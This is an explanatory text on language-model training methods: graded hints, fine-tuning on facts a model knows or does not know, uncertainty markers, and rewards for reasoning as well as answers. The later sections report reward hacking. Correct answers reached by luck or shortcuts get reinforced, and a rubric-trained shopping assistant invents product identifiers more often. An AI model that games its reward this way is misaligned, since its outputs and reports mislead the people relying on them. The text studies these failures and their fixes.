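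Other researchers try to make unsolved questions solvable. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model divide known solutions into steps and score each step's importance. They gave the model being trained the most important steps as hints, with more hints for questions it rarely solved. After every set number of attempts at a question, they removed the least important remaining hint, until none were left.

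The table of useless groups shows why hints could work. At a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no correct answer, so the model learns nothing from them. If a hint raises the rate to 30%, that share falls to 0.3%. But the model could learn to finish other people's solutions, so the hints eventually have to be removed.

Fang and colleagues report that Nemotron-1.5B's average score on six mathematics tests without hints rose from 55.5% to 62.6%, slightly above that of a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The gain combines the effects of extra training, question selection and the hints used in training, so we cannot tell from it how much the hints contributed.

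### Training on facts that a model sometimes recalls

Reinforcement learning needs the model to find at least one correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning can also use facts that the model never recalls, because it gives the model the correct answer and makes those words more likely. However, an influential experiment found that training on such facts can do harm.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted facts by how reliably PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered questions about them. They tested each question with ten prompts, each with a different set of four example questions. For each prompt, they took one greedy answer and 16 random samples. A fact was "highly known" if the greedy answer was always right, and "maybe known" if it was right with some prompts but not others. It was "weakly known" if only random samples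 were ever right, and "unknown" if no answer was right.

A maybe-known fact is not quite the same as an unstable question. The examples in the prompt changed between attempts, so the category mostly measures how sensitive answers are to the prompt, rather than how much they vary when the same prompt is repeated.

The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on facts from one category each and tested them on different facts. These are the results with training stopped at its best point:

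| Training facts | All test facts | Highly known | Maybe known | Weakly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 95.0% | 59.2% | 8.6% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 95.6% | 52.9% | 6.5% |

Training on maybe-known facts helped most with other maybe-known facts. Those other facts were not part of this training, so the model must have become better at recalling what it already knew. A model trained on a natural mixture of all four categories scored almost the same, 43.5%, which suggests that training data should include maybe-known facts but need not consist only of them.

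The model learned unknown facts slowly, and learning them damaged its recall of other facts. After much longer training on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on highly known test facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models acquire most of their facts in their original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

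If fine-tuning on unknown facts teaches a model to make things up, one remedy is to teach it to say it doesn't know them. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that uses the success rate to decide how strongly to train on a fact and when to add a marker meaning "I don't know".

The researchers had Llama 3.2-3B answer each training question five times, again with different examples before each attempt. If c of the five answers were correct, the fact's weight in training was

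(c + 1) / 6

A fact the model always recalled had six times the weight of one it never recalled. If none of the five answers was correct, the researchers added the marker after the correct answer. The trained model can then give an answer and mark it as doubtful, instead of having to choose between answering and refusing.

This is nearly the reverse of GRPO, in which a question the model always gets right provides no training signal. GRPO is meant to make occasional successes regular, while the weights here protect what the model already knows from being damaged by training on facts it doesn't know.

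R-Tuning, which only divides facts into known and unknown, put the marker on more of the model's correct answers than the new method did. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the rates were 50.2% for R-Tuning and 11.4% for the new method. On medical questions they were 75.3% and 21.6%, and on science questions 44.4% and 3.7%.

A model could achieve this just by using the marker less often, but the marked answers were also more likely to be wrong, as intended. On the science questions, 78% of marked answers were wrong, compared with 48% for R-Tuning. About 37% of all the model's science answers were wrong, so the marker helped identify wrong answers.

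Both the marker and the weights mattered. With equal weights, the model marked 22.3% of its correct HaluEval answers, about twice as many as with unequal weights. Accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, falling from 31.0% to 29.8% on HaluEval and from 20.4% to 18.5% on the medical questions.

Five attempts are too few to be sure that a model lacks a fact. A model that answers a question correctly 20% of the time will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time, and the method will then train it to express doubt about a fact it sometimes gets right. More samples would reduce such mistakes, but preparing the training data would take more computation.

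### Does training reward luck?

A program that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a sound solution and a lucky success. If one answer in eight is correct, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 regardless of its reasoning, and training makes every step of it more likely.

Sun and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a vision model with a reward based only on the box it drew. Of the boxes it newly got right, 15.8% came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. In examples from a similar model, the box was around a tray while the reasoning described a bucket, and around scissors while the reasoning described a knife.

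Wen and colleagues, who proposed counting only soundly reasoned answers in pass@k, proved that training should nevertheless favor sound reasoning under one condition: sound reasoning must lead to a correct answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, a the chance that such an attempt gives the right answer, and g the chance that a flawed attempt does. The success rate is

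p = sa + (1 − s)g

In a large group, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(a − g) / √(p(1 − p))

flawed reasoning: −s(a − g) / √(p(1 − p))

If a is greater than g, the first is positive and the second is negative. Some flawed attempts succeed and gain from it, but enough fail to make the average negative.

The minus sign hides a weakness, because the penalty on flawed reasoning depends on s. The table takes a = 90% and g = 10%:

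| Attempts with sound reasoning | Success rate | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed | Correct answers due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +0.80 | −0.80 | 10% |
| 10% | 18% | +1.87 | −0.21 | 50% |
| 1% | 10.8% | +2.55 | −0.03 | 92% |

As sound reasoning becomes rare, the expected penalty on flawed reasoning shrinks to zero. A sound attempt still gets a large advantage, but when s is 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no sound attempts. In those groups, only lucky correct answers are rewarded. A question with a low success rate can therefore be good training material, but only if the model occasionally solves it through sound reasoning instead of always getting the answer by luck.

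The condition can also fail. Suppose a sound method has many steps and gives the right answer 60% of the time, while a shortcut works on that question 95% of the time. If the model uses each in half of its attempts, the sound method has an average advantage of −0.42 and the shortcut +0.42. Training will then favor the shortcut. A teacher can reinforce a shortcut in the same way by praising a pupil who answers −3 to (−8) − (−5) without asking how the pupil got it. Including variants of the question on which the shortcut fails should reverse this effect in training.

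The theorem also treats all flawed reasoning as one group. Even when training makes flawed reasoning less likely on average, it can make a particular bad rule more likely if that rule usually gives the right answer.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

A more direct remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasoning. Mang and colleagues trained their small Qwen3 model with rewards from a second model, which scores each whole solution between 0 and 1 against a rubric written for that problem. A correct answer reached through an invalid argument therefore receives a lower reward than a sound solution.

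This raised the model's verified pass@1024 on AIME 2024, which counts only solutions with acceptable reasoning, from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps, where the right result follows invalid working, became 71% less common. The first gain is only about 11 of the test's 30 problems, and a model checked the reasoning. Still, both changes are large, and they suggest that much of the earlier bad reasoning was a habit that rewarding correct answers had not removed.

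Sun and colleagues reward the reasoning without a judge. After the model has written its reasoning, the software replaces the model's answer with the correct one and measures how probable the model finds it. Reasoning about a bucket should make the bucket's position probable, and reasoning about a sponge should not. If R is this probability, averaged over the tokens of the correct answer, a further reward ties it to the box that the model actually drew:

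(overlap − 0.1) × R

The reward is high only when the reasoning supports the correct box and the model's box is close to it. If the reasoning points to the right place but the model's box misses it, the reward is negative.

With both additions, the model named the right object and drew a correct box on 63.7% of typical requests, up from 61.4%. On unusual requests, such as looking for a chair to stand on, the share rose from 54.4% to 56.5%. Adding only the second reward made results slightly worse, which suggests that matching the answer to the reasoning helps little until the reasoning improves.

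Rubrics have to separate good answers from bad ones for the same reason questions do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asked about safe testosterone levels. When a model narrowed the question to what a particular 2018 guideline said, all four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so the rubric provided no training signal. When the researchers turned the question into a case about a powerlifter's test results, 10 of the 13 criteria had both passes and failures.

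A model can also learn to satisfy a rubric in unwanted ways. Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant with criteria specific to each request, which raised its helpfulness score from 54.8 to 69.7. But its rate of invented product identifiers rose from 11.3% to 29.5%, and it recommended the same product twice far more often. After they added five general criteria aimed at these faults, the rate of invented identifiers fell to 7.7%, with almost no loss of helpfulness.
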